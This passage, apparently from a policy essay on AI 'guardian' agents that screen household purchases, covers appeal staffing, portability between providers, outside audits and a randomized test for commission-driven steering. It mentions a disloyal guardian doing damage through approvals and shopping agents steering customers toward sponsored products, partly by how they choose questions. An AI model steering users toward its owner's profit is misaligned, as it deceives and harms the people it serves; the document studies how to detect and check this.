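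An appeal should go to someone who doesn't profit from the decision, but this could require a lot of staff. At about 1.2 false blocks per household a day, as with auto mode, a million households would have 1.2 million false blocks a day. If users appealed 1 in 1,000 of these and each appeal took 15 minutes, reviewing them would take 300 hours a day, or about 40 full-time staff. That seems affordable for a company with a million customers, but not if one user in ten appealed. Users also need a way to challenge actions the guardian allowed, since a disloyal guardian would do most of its damage through approvals.

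If users can easily leave, a guardian's owner has another reason to behave well. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to explore applying existing data portability rules to agents from the outset. A user changing guardians would need to take their rules, their list of known payees and the history behind each entry, in a format the new provider can read. The user should cancel their old passwords and keys and give the new provider fresh ones, because the old provider could keep copies. Sofi argues that businesses need portability between cloud companies as well as between models. The same applies to guardians, since a choice of five is worth less if all five depend on one cloud company that can set their terms.

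Portability doesn't help employees, who can't choose their employer's guardian, or the customer trying to cancel a subscription. They depend more on outside inspection, which researchers have begun to do for AI shopping advice. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) audits product recommendations from major providers and observes that most earlier research tested models through developer APIs instead of the products consumers use. Those tests can miss sponsored content or standing instructions that a company adds to its consumer product.

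An inspector with access to the platform could test for steering directly:

1. Create a large set of ordinary shopping requests, with a simulated customer who answers the agent's questions from a fixed list of preferences.
2. Run half of the requests, chosen at random, on the normal system.
3. Run the other half with all information about commissions removed from every part of the system, including the part that chooses the questions.
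4. Compare how often the agent buys products that pay a commission, and how often the guardian holds those purchases.

If commissions raised the share of sponsored purchases from 25% to 30%, the inspector would need about 1,250 requests in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A test that started after the agent had asked its questions would miss the steering that *Selective Elicitation* describes.

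Nadella also calls for companies to tell affected people promptly when a system fails and to share which controls failed. For a guardian, these disclosures should include rules that worked as written but favoured the owner. An owner is unlikely to volunteer this, so a regulator would probably have to require it and choose the inspectors.
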